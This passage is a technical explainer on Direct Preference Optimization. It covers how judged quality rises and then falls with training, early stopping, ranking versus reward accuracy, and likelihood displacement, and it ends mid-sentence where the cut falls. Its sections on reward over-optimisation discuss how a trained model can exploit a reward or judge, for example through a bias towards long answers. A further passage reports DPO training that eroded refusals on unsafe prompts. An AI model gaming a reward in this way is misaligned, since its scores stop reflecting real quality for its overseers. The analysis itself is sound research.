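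Rafailov and colleagues replaced the gold score with GPT-4 win rates, and the curve fitted their results well. They found this somewhat surprising because the curve describes a process that DPO doesn't include. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the language model kept generating new responses, and a separate reward model kept scoring them, including responses unlike any in its training data.

The evidence for this exact formula is weaker than the evidence that judged quality rises and then falls. The formula had half the error of a parabola in the KL divergence, but a parabola in d fit about as well. The logarithmic curve and the parabola in d differ mostly far beyond the peak, where the parabola falls to zero at twice the peak distance and the logarithmic curve at 2.7 times. On both curves, stopping at half the best distance loses less quality than going to twice that distance.

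The formula also has problems near d = 0. Gao and colleagues shifted their scores so that the untrained model had a reward of zero, but a model that has only learned from example summaries already wins some comparisons, so its win rate there isn't zero. They also warned that their curve probably fails near the origin, because its slope there is infinite.

Fitting the curve to the first few checkpoints would not reliably predict where the peak will be, because the peak depends exponentially on α/β′. In the example above, raising that ratio by 10%, from 2.5 to 2.75, moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 33. A few win rates with errors of three points each would not determine the ratio that precisely. Each point on the curve also requires newly generated responses.

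KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, in which the model generates n responses and the reward model selects one, for a similar gain in quality. Some changes to a model can increase divergence without affecting quality, so a given KL value may be past the peak in quality for one loss, model or dataset and well short of it for another.

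### Why models with the same loss can differ

Rafailov and colleagues attribute these results to how little the preference pairs constrain the model. Each pair constrains only the log-ratio gap between its two responses, and the loss does not directly include the vast number of other possible responses to the prompt.

The smallest example has one prompt and three possible responses. The dataset contains two labels, one from an annotator who preferred the first response to the second and one from an annotator who preferred the second to the first. If the reference model gives the first two responses equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest when the trained model does too. This is true of a model that produces each of them half the time, but also of a model that almost never produces either and nearly always gives the third response, which no annotator has seen.

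The same freedom exists without contradictory labels. Suppose the reference model gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, and the dataset contains only one label, which marks the first response as preferred to the second.

| | First response (chosen) | Second response (rejected) | Third response (in no pair) | h | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.640 |
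| Model B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.10 | 0.640 |

Both models make the chosen response three times as probable as the rejected one, so their log-ratio gap, margin, loss and accuracy are identical. Model B is the better model if the third response is good, but useless if it is gibberish. It has made the chosen response much less probable than before, as many real DPO runs do.

In a real language model, all responses share the same parameters, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside the dataset, in ways that depend on the network and the optimiser. Rafailov and colleagues studied this with a toy problem in which a recurrent network makes three choices in a row, each from three options. They trained the network on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, much of the probability moved to sequences that were not in the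 pair. When they repeated the DPO experiment three times, the probability ended up on different sequences. The toy problem deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data, so it shows that this can happen under these losses, but not how often it happens in large models.

Length is one property that can drift in this way. For each Pythia checkpoint, the researchers measured how much response length explained the variation in the log-ratio across the model's own samples. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models held close to the reference. They hypothesise that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or must stay near the reference. Adding a length penalty to the loss changed the balance between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, so length can't be the only problem.

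The reference model is supposed to limit such drift. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the model currently generates, whereas in DPO the restraint works only through the responses in the dataset. Pipano and colleagues proved that the DPO loss can also be derived from a version of the RLHF objective whose penalty covers only those responses. Deriving DPO from a full KL penalty therefore does not guarantee that a trained model stays close to the reference everywhere.

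Nguyen and colleagues measured how the restraint weakens in a problem with four possible responses. They compared the gradient of the true KL divergence with the gradient of the squared log-ratio gap, the part of the loss that acts as a restraint. At high β, when the model stayed near the reference, the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction. At low β they soon diverged and could point in opposite directions. This fits the Pythia runs, in which the damage came mainly at small β.

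This explains how loss and quality can diverge, but not why quality first rises and then falls. One plausible explanation is that early updates mostly reinforce broad differences between good and bad summaries, which carry over to new responses, while later updates widen the gaps in ways that don't. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it directly.

### Stopping at the lowest evaluation loss

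The standard remedy for a model that gets worse with training is early stopping, which means measuring the loss on held-out pairs at intervals and keeping the checkpoint with the lowest loss. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tried this on DPO runs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their own method, PEPO, trains several small DPO-style add-ons to one model, each on a separate part of the data, and at generation time favours responses that all of them give a reasonable probability.

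They trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters at β = 0.1 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions with responses from many language models. After every epoch, the current model answered the 805 prompts of the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged its answers against those of the starting model. DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably. In an appendix, they plot the evaluation loss of the DPO runs and mark the epochs with the lowest loss and the highest win rate. The checkpoint with the lowest loss had a lower win rate than the best checkpoint, and higher evaluation losses tended to go with better win rates.

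All their runs used one random seed, so the exact epochs might shift in a repeat experiment. The general finding agrees with the results on Pythia and Qwen3.

A rising evaluation loss looks like a clear sign of damage, but a few pairs can cause it. A correctly ranked pair can lower its loss only to zero, while a wrongly ranked pair has a loss roughly equal to the size of its negative margin, with no upper limit. Consider 100 held-out pairs at two checkpoints:

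| Checkpoint | Pairs and their margins | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 70 at +1, 30 at −0.5 | 70% | 0.51 |
| Later | 75 at +3, 20 at −0.5, 5 at −8 | 75% | 0.63 |

The later model ranks more pairs correctly and by wider margins, yet its average loss is higher. The five pairs with margins of −8 contribute 0.40 of the 0.63, and without them the average would be 0.24. These pairs might be mislabelled, or might each contain two odd responses that the model would never write. A model can become very wrong about such pairs while its own responses improve.

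The loss can also rise without any outliers, when all margins grow together. Doubling every margin leaves the accuracy unchanged but raises the loss once the model is more confident than the labels justify. The evaluation loss is therefore lowest when the model's confidence best matches the reliability of the labels. This match is a sensible goal for a model that predicts preferences, but overconfidence about existing pairs may do little harm in a model that writes responses, especially if it always picks the most probable next token, as the models in the PEPO experiments did.

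Barla and colleagues do not report how the margins were distributed, so it is uncertain which of these effects occurred. A developer can find out by saving the loss of every held-out pair instead of only the average. If the average rises while the median falls, a minority of pairs is causing the rise. Per-pair losses can explain the loss curve, but a developer still has to read or judge the generated responses to find out whether they are better.

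### Stopping on judged samples

Barla and colleagues go further, and write that early stopping is "not an option" because developers can't monitor the quality of generated responses during training. If that were true, developers would have to choose an algorithm that doesn't over-optimise. But the paper's own experiments contradict it. Barla and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every epoch, generated responses with it and had a local model judge them. When they compare PEPO with two rival methods, they report each method at its best epoch, which is early stopping by win rate, applied retrospectively.

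Nor was the idea new. Zhao and colleagues had used a ranking model to choose a SLiC checkpoint in 2023.

For an 8-billion-parameter model, Barla and colleagues report that generating and judging the 805 responses took about 30 minutes on one Nvidia GH200 processor, or 1.25 hours on an older A100. An epoch of ordinary training took 3.61 hours, though they don't specify on which processor. The 30 minutes are for PEPO, which runs several add-ons for every token, so a plain DPO model should take less time.

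The table uses the GH200 figure and assumes that the time is proportional to the number of prompts.

| Prompts judged | Standard error near a 50% win rate | Time per checkpoint | Added to an epoch by one check | Added to an epoch by four checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 4 minutes | 2% | 7% |
| 256 | 3.1 points | 10 minutes | 4% | 18% |
| 805 | 1.8 points | 30 minutes | 14% | 55% |

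One full check per epoch takes little time, but it would have been far too infrequent for the Pythia runs, in which the best checkpoint often came in the first quarter of the only epoch. Four checks with 256 prompts each would have caught that peak and taken less than a fifth of the training time. A developer can reduce the delay further by running the checks on a second machine while training continues, and going back to an earlier checkpoint if the win rate has dropped.

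The number of prompts needed depends on the size of the drop. With 256 prompts, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 4.4 points, if the errors are independent. That is small enough to detect the fall from 51.8% to 34.7% that Pipano and colleagues measured over four epochs, but too large to clearly detect the 6.8-point fall between the first and second epochs, for which 805 prompts would probably be enough. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps, because some of the variation between prompts cancels.

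The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, a bias that *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* lists among its concerns about checkpoint selection. If five checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 3.1 points, the highest score will be 3.6 points too high on average. Choosing that checkpoint does no harm, but the developer should measure its win rate again on fresh prompts before reporting it.

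The judge can also be wrong. A judge biased towards long answers will give higher scores to checkpoints that write them, and stopping at the highest-scoring checkpoint builds that bias into the model. This is a milder problem than training on the judge's scores, since the judge is only used to choose among a handful of checkpoints. Having people read a few dozen responses from the leading checkpoints is a reasonable safeguard.

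A larger β is another way to avoid going past the peak. In reinforcement-learning experiments, Gao and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping sooner, with the model following the same curve but stopping earlier on it. If DPO behaves similarly, a developer could raise β instead of cutting the run short, but would still have to generate and judge responses to learn which β is high enough.

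## Ranking accuracy in DPO runs on human dialogue preferences

The accuracy in a DPO log counts a pair as correct if the chosen response has gained more probability than the rejected one since training began, even if the rejected response is still more probable. Ranking accuracy leaves out the reference model and counts a pair as correct only if the trained model gives the chosen response the higher probability.

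Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that DPO barely improved ranking accuracy, even on the training pairs. They ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, using HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers talked to an assistant and picked the better of two replies. They consider ranking accuracy more practical than the measure based on the trained model's ratio to the reference, because developers generate text from the trained model alone, but they do not propose it as a measure of quality.

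### One pair under both measures

Suppose the log-probability of the rejected response is 20 nats higher than that of the chosen one under the reference model. A nat is one unit of natural log-probability, a factor of about 2.7, so the rejected response is nearly 500 million times as probable. Gaps of this size are ordinary between whole responses. At 2 nats per token, ten extra tokens are enough. Training then closes 5 of the 20 nats:

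| | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | −120 | −118 |
| Log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −103 |
| Lead of the rejected response | 20 | 15 |

The log-ratio gap h is 2 + 3 = 5. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474. The pair is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy, because the rejected response is still about 3 million times as probable as the chosen one.

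The opposite can also happen. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability 20 nats higher than the rejected one, and training reduces this gap to 15, the pair is wrong under reward accuracy but correct under ranking accuracy.

### Ranking accuracy before training

Ranking accuracy, unlike reward accuracy, has a meaningful value before preference training starts. Chen and colleagues measured it on random samples of 1,000 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points.

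| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs | Training pairs, averaged per token | Test pairs, averaged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.8% | 46.0% | 52.7% | 49.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 46.6% | 46.4% | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% | 46.3% | 53.8% | 52.1% |

These are the models as published. The DPO runs started from supervised fine-tuned versions, but fine-tuning on the chosen responses did not raise ranking accuracy much.

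The accuracies in the first two columns are below 50%, probably because chosen responses tend to be longer and so have lower total log-probabilities. Averaging over tokens removes most of the effect of length, but nobody knows how to generate text from the averaged probabilities, so the corrected accuracy doesn't describe a model that a developer could use.

Length may explain most of the result. All 14 models in the paper's HH-RLHF table score between 46.0% and 47.0% on the training pairs, including two that had already been trained with DPO. GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B tie, so the measure mainly reflects the dataset.

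### Falling loss with few reversals

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs and Llama 2 for one. In each run, they tracked 1,000 training pairs, grouped by whether the reference model and the current model each ranked them correctly.

The loss fell steadily, but few pairs changed order. In the Pythia run that the paper describes in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had switched to the correct order when the validation loss reached its minimum. Most GPT-2 and Pythia seeds reached that minimum at the end of the first epoch. If Pythia's ranking accuracy started near the published 46.6%, these switches could have raised it to about 52% at most, and the gain would have been smaller because some pairs switched from the correct order to the wrong one.

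The paper attributes the falling loss mostly to pairs that were already in the correct order and whose margins kept widening. Wrongly ranked pairs can also lower the loss while staying in the wrong order, as the 20-nat pair does when its loss drops to 0.474. The DPO loss does not single out wrongly ranked pairs for correction. At the first step, every pair has the same gradient weight, whether or not the reference model ranks it correctly.

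Ranking accuracy rose substantially in the longer runs, but only well after validation loss had started to climb. By then the model had trained on each pair several times, so memorisation is a likely cause of the rise in accuracy.

### How far the loss must fall to flip a pair

Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected response:

$$c=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)$$

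The trained model's log-ratio between the chosen and rejected responses is h − c, so the pair is in the correct order once h reaches c. Since the DPO loss falls as h rises, this is the same as a condition on the loss, which is the paper's main theorem:

$$\text{correct ranking}\iff L_{\text{DPO}}\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)=\log\left(1+e^{-\beta c}\right)$$

| c | Loss required at β = 0.1 | Gradient weight at that point, β = 0.1 | Loss required at β = 0.01 |
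|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 | 0.38 | 0.668 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.598 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.474 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.313 |

At β = 0.1, a pair with c = 50 must reach a loss of 0.0067 to be ranked correctly, and its gradient has almost vanished by then. A pair with c = −20 starts in the correct order and stays there unless its loss rises above 2.13. The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs are in the correct order. A smaller β raises the loss at which the c = 50 pair becomes correctly ranked, but its log-ratio gap still has to grow by the same number of nats.

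Chen and colleagues conclude that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be virtually impossible to correct. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it only converts an ordering into a loss value and doesn't show how easily an optimiser can reach that value. The evidence comes from experiments, in which the pairs ranked correctly at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss were mostly those the reference model had already ranked correctly.

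The limit is stricter for IPO. Its squared loss is smallest when h equals a fixed target, so any pair whose c exceeds the target is still misordered at zero loss. With a target of 10, the 20-nat pair would end with the rejected response 10 nats ahead.

A perfectly trained DPO model would also leave some pairs in the wrong order. If a share α of annotators prefers the chosen response, the loss is lowest at

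$$h^*=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With α = 0.75 and β = 0.1, h* is 11, which is too small to flip the 20-nat pair. Flipping it would require agreement above 88%. Chen and colleagues used this formula to estimate the ranking accuracy that several published models would have after perfect training. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, on a dataset with four annotators per pair, they estimated 90% to 100%, depending on β, while the measured accuracy was 42%.

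The 90% figure is hard to reconcile with the formula. The paper treats unanimity as odds of roughly 1,000 to 1, so at its largest β, 10, the log-probability gap between the two responses should change by only about 0.7 nats, even for a unanimous pair. That could raise a reference model's ranking accuracy from 42% to 90% only if about half of all pairs were within 0.7 nats of a tie, which is unlikely for responses of normal length. The true shortfall may be much smaller than the paper reports.

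Training also probably should not flip every pair. In the hardest printed example, with c = 457.6, a user thanks the assistant for its advice about VPN services. The chosen response is a long paragraph of further tips and the rejected one is "You're welcome." A helpful paragraph can be worded in so many ways that each wording has a tiny probability. A model could therefore give long, useful replies nearly every time and still assign "You're welcome." a higher probability than any one of them. The average loss on this pair across the three seeds was 3.05, so in at least one run training had moved the pair further in the wrong direction.

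### Ranking accuracy and win rate, early and late

Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with the quality of generated text, using checkpoints of Pythia 2.8B saved during one epoch of DPO. Each checkpoint answered 500 training prompts, and GPT-4 judged its answers against the reference model's to give a win rate. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the weights had moved some distance from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. Training and test loss also kept falling, so none of the usual curves showed when the win rate began to decline.

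They then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying c in the loss by a factor γ, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. At γ = 0 the loss ignores the reference and directly rewards a correct ranking, while γ = 1 is ordinary DPO. Across the models with γ of 1.25 or more, which stayed closer to the reference, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. With a weaker reference term, the two measures no longer moved together. The researchers speculate that widening margins too far damages the writing ability a model acquired in pre-training.

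This matches the rise and fall of win rates in the Reddit summarisation runs, where reward accuracy was no better a guide to them. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025), by two of the same researchers, later gave a theoretical reason. It argues that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs ignores how often the model would produce those responses, and proves that only a form of win rate accounts for both what people prefer and how often each output occurs. Sampling new pairs from the model throughout training would not fully fix DPO, because its loss could still fall without the win rate rising.

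More recent work suggests that raising ranking accuracy can still help. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls the fading gradient on wrongly ranked pairs "premature satisfaction". Its method, HyPO, sets c to zero in the loss whenever the reference model favours the rejected response. For the 20-nat pair after 5 nats of progress, the gradient weight at β = 0.1 is 0.38 under DPO and 0.82 under HyPO. As a side effect, a HyPO run starts with a loss above 0.693 even when nothing is wrong.

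Yuan and colleagues compared three methods on Llama-3-8B, all starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The win rates are against GPT-4 and corrected for length.

| Method | Held-out ranking accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| DPO plus supervised loss on chosen responses | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| HyPO | 60.4% | 28.8% |

Here the two measures rank the methods in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the table compares finished models, whereas Chen and colleagues found a disagreement that developed during a run. Yuan and colleagues also warn that HyPO may amplify label noise. When a label is wrong and the reference model favours the other response, HyPO pushes harder than DPO to fit the wrong label.

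### Held-out accuracy as a test of data quality

Held-out accuracy is better suited to comparing sets of training labels. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning*, used it to measure the damage from bad preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback with DPO and corrupted 20% or 40% of the training pairs. In each corrupted pair, they replaced the chosen response with a rejected response to another prompt, and the rejected response with a chosen response to another prompt. They did not alter the held-out pairs.

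They report accuracy at the end of training and the normalised area under the accuracy curve, which is roughly the average accuracy over the whole run. The table gives their results for ordinary DPO, averaged over five seeds.

| Corrupted training pairs | Average accuracy over the run | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 53.9% |
| 20% | 53.8% | 50.1% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 43.0% |

With 20% of labels corrupted, average ranking accuracy over the run fell by 2.3 points. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.3 points, so this much corruption is clearly visible in the curve. Averaging over the run makes the result less dependent on one noisy checkpoint, but it combines how fast a model learns with how accurate it ends up. In all three conditions, final accuracy is below the average, so accuracy must have been higher earlier in the run, even with clean labels.

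The paper doesn't specify whether the 43.0% "preference accuracy" is a reward accuracy or a ranking accuracy. If it is a reward accuracy, it would show that training moved most held-out pairs in the wrong direction, even though 60% of the training pairs were sound. If it is a ranking accuracy, it could be close to the model's starting value, since the HH-RLHF baselines were also below 50%. The differences between conditions are informative either way, because all conditions used the same model and held-out pairs.

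Without such a comparison, a low accuracy could mean that the training labels are bad, the held-out labels are bad, or the pairs are hard to tell apart. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reports that an independent reward model disagreed with the dataset's label on 22.9% of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs whose labels had not been deliberately corrupted. Some of these disagreements must be the reward model's mistakes, but the labels are evidently imperfect too. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), which measures reward accuracy after flipping up to 40% of the training labels, reduces this problem by removing test pairs whose two responses have similar quality scores.

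Random errors in the held-out labels shrink differences without reversing them. If a share s of those labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a has an expected measured accuracy of

$$a_{\text{measured}}=s+(1-2s)\,a$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a fall in true accuracy from 70% to 60% appears as a fall from 66% to 58%. Systematic errors are more serious because a developer usually takes the training and held-out pairs from the same dataset. If annotators consistently favoured longer answers, both sets contain that bias, and the accuracy curve rises as the model learns it.

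A drop in held-out accuracy may also have little effect on the text a model generates. Jia and colleagues tested their final models on two benchmarks of how well generated responses follow precise instructions. Between clean training and 40% corruption, ordinary DPO's held-out accuracy fell by 11 points, but its score went from 24.2% to 24.3% on LiveBench-IF and from 12.8% to 12.5% on IFBench. They also tried a filter that discards a pair when its gradient points against the average gradient of the other pairs in its batch. At 40% corruption, this filter raised final accuracy from 43.0% to 52.0% but did not improve either benchmark score.

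In its language-model experiments, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures performance by the quality of the trained model. Its method keeps a comparison at full weight if the model's ranking matches the label, and corrects only the comparisons where the two differ. At every rate of flipped labels, the model trained this way scored higher than one trained with DPO on clean labels.

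## Runs in which the preferred response becomes less likely

A DPO log records the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses separately, as well as the accuracy and margin calculated from them. By the end of many runs the chosen reward is negative, which means that training has made the preferred responses less probable than under the reference model. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sign of damage.

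### Three runs on a customer-service benchmark

In one recent set of runs, a negative chosen reward coincided with clear damage. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B for tau2-bench. (This is not the Tang of *Generalized Preference Optimization*.) In tau2-bench, a model talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and carries out actions such as cancelling a booking. Its 375 tasks cover an airline (50), retail (114), telecoms (114) and banking (97).

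The training set had only 161 preference pairs, all from the model's own attempts. Tang compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same task and found the point where they diverged. The next action in the successful attempt became the chosen response, and the next action in the failed one became the rejected response.

Tang tried 16 configurations, varying β, the learning rate and the number of steps. The model's benchmark score improved in runs whose chosen reward stayed positive. In runs with a negative chosen reward, the model lost skills it had before, despite larger margins. The paper tabulates three of the 16 runs. The rejected rewards and log-ratios below follow from the numbers in its table.

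| | R2#4 | R2#5 | R2#6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Margin | 2.83 | 3.93 | 5.05 |
| Chosen reward | +0.03 | −0.28 | −1.16 |
| Rejected reward | −2.80 | −4.21 | −6.21 |
| Chosen log-ratio (reward ÷ β) | +0.15 | −1.4 | −7.7 |
| Result | average score rises from 0.338 to 0.355 | banking score falls to 0.01 | severe forgetting in airline and retail |

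A developer choosing by margin or accuracy would have picked R2#6, the worst of the three runs. In that run, a typical chosen action became over 2,000 times less probable than at the start. This figure assumes that the chosen rewards in the table include β, which the paper's formula leaves out. If the table leaves it out too, the log-ratios are −0.28 and −1.16, and the damage came with a much smaller fall in probability, but both values are still negative.

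The evidence is thin, though. R2#5 differs from R2#4 only in its 50 extra steps, while R2#6 has those extra steps plus a higher learning rate and a lower β. At eight pairs per step, 100 steps are about five passes through the 161 pairs, and 150 steps are more than seven. So the runs with negative chosen rewards also trained harder on a tiny dataset. In these three runs, a large margin predicts damage as well as a negative chosen reward, and stopping once the margin passed 3 would have picked the same run. Tang found the sign of the chosen reward more informative across all 16 runs, but the paper gives no figures for the other 13.

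The scores are also noisy. With 97 banking tasks, a score of 0.01 means about one task solved, compared with about six before DPO. R2#4's improvement from 0.338 to 0.355 has a standard error of roughly 0.02 over the three rounds of evaluation, or somewhat less because both models attempted the same tasks. Tang also picked R2#4 because it scored highest of the 16 on the same tasks that had supplied the training pairs, so the improvement is probably overstated.

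Some damage is unrelated to the chosen reward. Tang's system adds a planning prompt that guides the model's choice of tools. An earlier version of the training left this prompt out of the pairs but used it in deployment, and the average score fell from 0.349 to 0.296. The rewards in a DPO log are computed only on the prompts in the training data, so they could not have shown this mismatch.

### How both probabilities can fall while the margin grows

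The DPO loss depends only on the log-ratio gap h, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely. That doesn't explain why both likelihoods fall so often.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived a condition for it. (They are a different group from the HyPO researchers.) Write g_w for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_l for that of the rejected one. A step of gradient descent with step size η on one pair changes the parameters by

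$$\Delta\theta=C\,(g_w-g_l),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$$

For a small step, the change in a log-probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with Δθ. This gives

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives C‖g_w − g_l‖², which cannot be negative, so the gap never shrinks. But the chosen response becomes more probable only if g_w · g_l is smaller than ‖g_w‖², and the rejected response becomes less probable only if g_w · g_l is smaller than ‖g_l‖². The paper calls this dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

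A model with two parameters is enough to show all three outcomes. Take C = 0.1:

| g_w | g_l | ‖g_w‖² | ‖g_l‖² | g_w · g_l | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (−1, 4) | 5 | 17 | 2 | +0.3 | −1.5 | +1.8 |
| (2, 1) | (4, 1) | 5 | 17 | 9 | −0.4 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| (4, 1) | (2, 1) | 17 | 5 | 9 | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

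In the second row, suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10. The step lowers the chosen response's probability to 0.067 and the rejected one's to 0.045. At β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.673, and the pair now counts as correct. The combined probability of all other responses rises from 0.80 to 0.89, and the loss does not determine which of them gain.

The case in the second row is common, because the gradient of the rejected response is often longer than that of the preferred response. This can also destabilise training, as in the Cantonese runs of the next section. The case in the third row also occurs. When Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities drifted upwards in one Mistral 7B run and downwards in one Llama-3 8B run.

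The inner product is large when the two responses contain the same tokens in similar contexts. Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When both responses continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients for the two contrasting words pointed in opposite directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost parallel.

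However, in the runs with shared endings, the chosen response became less likely even though the measured gradients satisfied the condition for it to become more likely. The researchers suggest that the small-step approximation was not accurate enough. The condition is therefore more useful for explaining the general tendency than for predicting an individual run.

It also shows the drawback of a common remedy, adding a supervised loss on the chosen response, which gives g_w extra weight in the update. In the second row of the table, the chosen response rises once g_w has more than 1.8 times the weight of g_l. Above 1.89 times, the rejected response rises too, and at exactly twice the weight both rise by 0.1 and the gap stops growing. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its norm. In this example that gives a ratio of 1.84, which is inside the narrow range where the chosen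 response rises and the rejected response falls.

### Where the lost probability goes

The average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes it as a critical issue for DPO and related methods.

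To find which responses gain the probability that the preferred one loses, models were each trained on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-word responses. The table gives the preferred word's probability at the start of training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen and rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
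|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", and other spellings of "no" |

The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't by itself distinguish benign from catastrophic displacement. The largest fall was harmless because the model still output yes, while the smallest moved probability towards the opposite answer.

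The probability of these one-word responses fell, while that of the one-word labels in the GPT-2 experiment rose. Both groups proved that a one-word chosen response can't become less likely in simplified models where training changes only the last layer. Razin and colleagues trained the whole network, which also changes the internal representation of the prompt and allows the probability to fall.

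The same effect occurs in safety training. In one experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each generated two responses to each unsafe prompt. Each model was then trained on its own pairs, with refusals labelled as preferred over compliance. The share of training prompts that Llama refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and training the models to prefer one refusal over another made refusals in general less likely.

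Razin and colleagues can identify such pairs before training. The score they use has the same form as the condition on gradients, but with the model's hidden states (its internal representations of the text so far) in place of gradients:

$$\text{score}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

Here H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden states over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response. When models were trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, the chosen log-probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in groups with low scores. Edit distance, a simple measure of how much text two responses share, did not predict the fall, so the effect of shared words in the GPT-2 experiment does not carry over directly to ordinary data. Training only on the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the loss of refusals. Adding a supervised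 loss on the chosen response also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less.

### When a lower likelihood gave better output

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that keeping the chosen response likely is not a good goal in itself. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, for at most one epoch per run, using the DPO, IPO and hinge losses with six settings for each. The models then answered 433 prompts covering code, reasoning, questions about given texts and responses of a set length. A reward model scored each answer against one from another model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the difference in scores gave a win probability.

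The win probability was highest when the chosen responses had a moderate likelihood. A curve with a single peak fitted the results better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by about a quarter at both model sizes. The best models did not combine the highest chosen likelihood with the lowest rejected likelihood. Under DPO and IPO, the win probability declined after about 1,000 steps in the runs with very large gaps between the two likelihoods. At 32 pairs per batch, that is roughly half of the 62,600 pairs in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets used.

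Shi and colleagues think a slightly lower likelihood of the preferred response helps because it makes the output more varied. On two sets of trivia questions, which test recall of facts, however, models that gave the preferred response a higher likelihood answered more accurately.

They also added to DPO a supervised loss on the chosen responses, with several weights. This term hardly affected performance when it left the likelihood of the chosen responses unchanged, and could make performance worse when it raised that likelihood. A developer who adds it only to keep the chosen reward positive may therefore get worse open-ended answers.

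### Two warning signs in the next-token probabilities

If some fall is useful, a developer needs to know when it has gone too far. Shi and colleagues propose two signals, both computed from the ten most probable next tokens. The first is their entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them:

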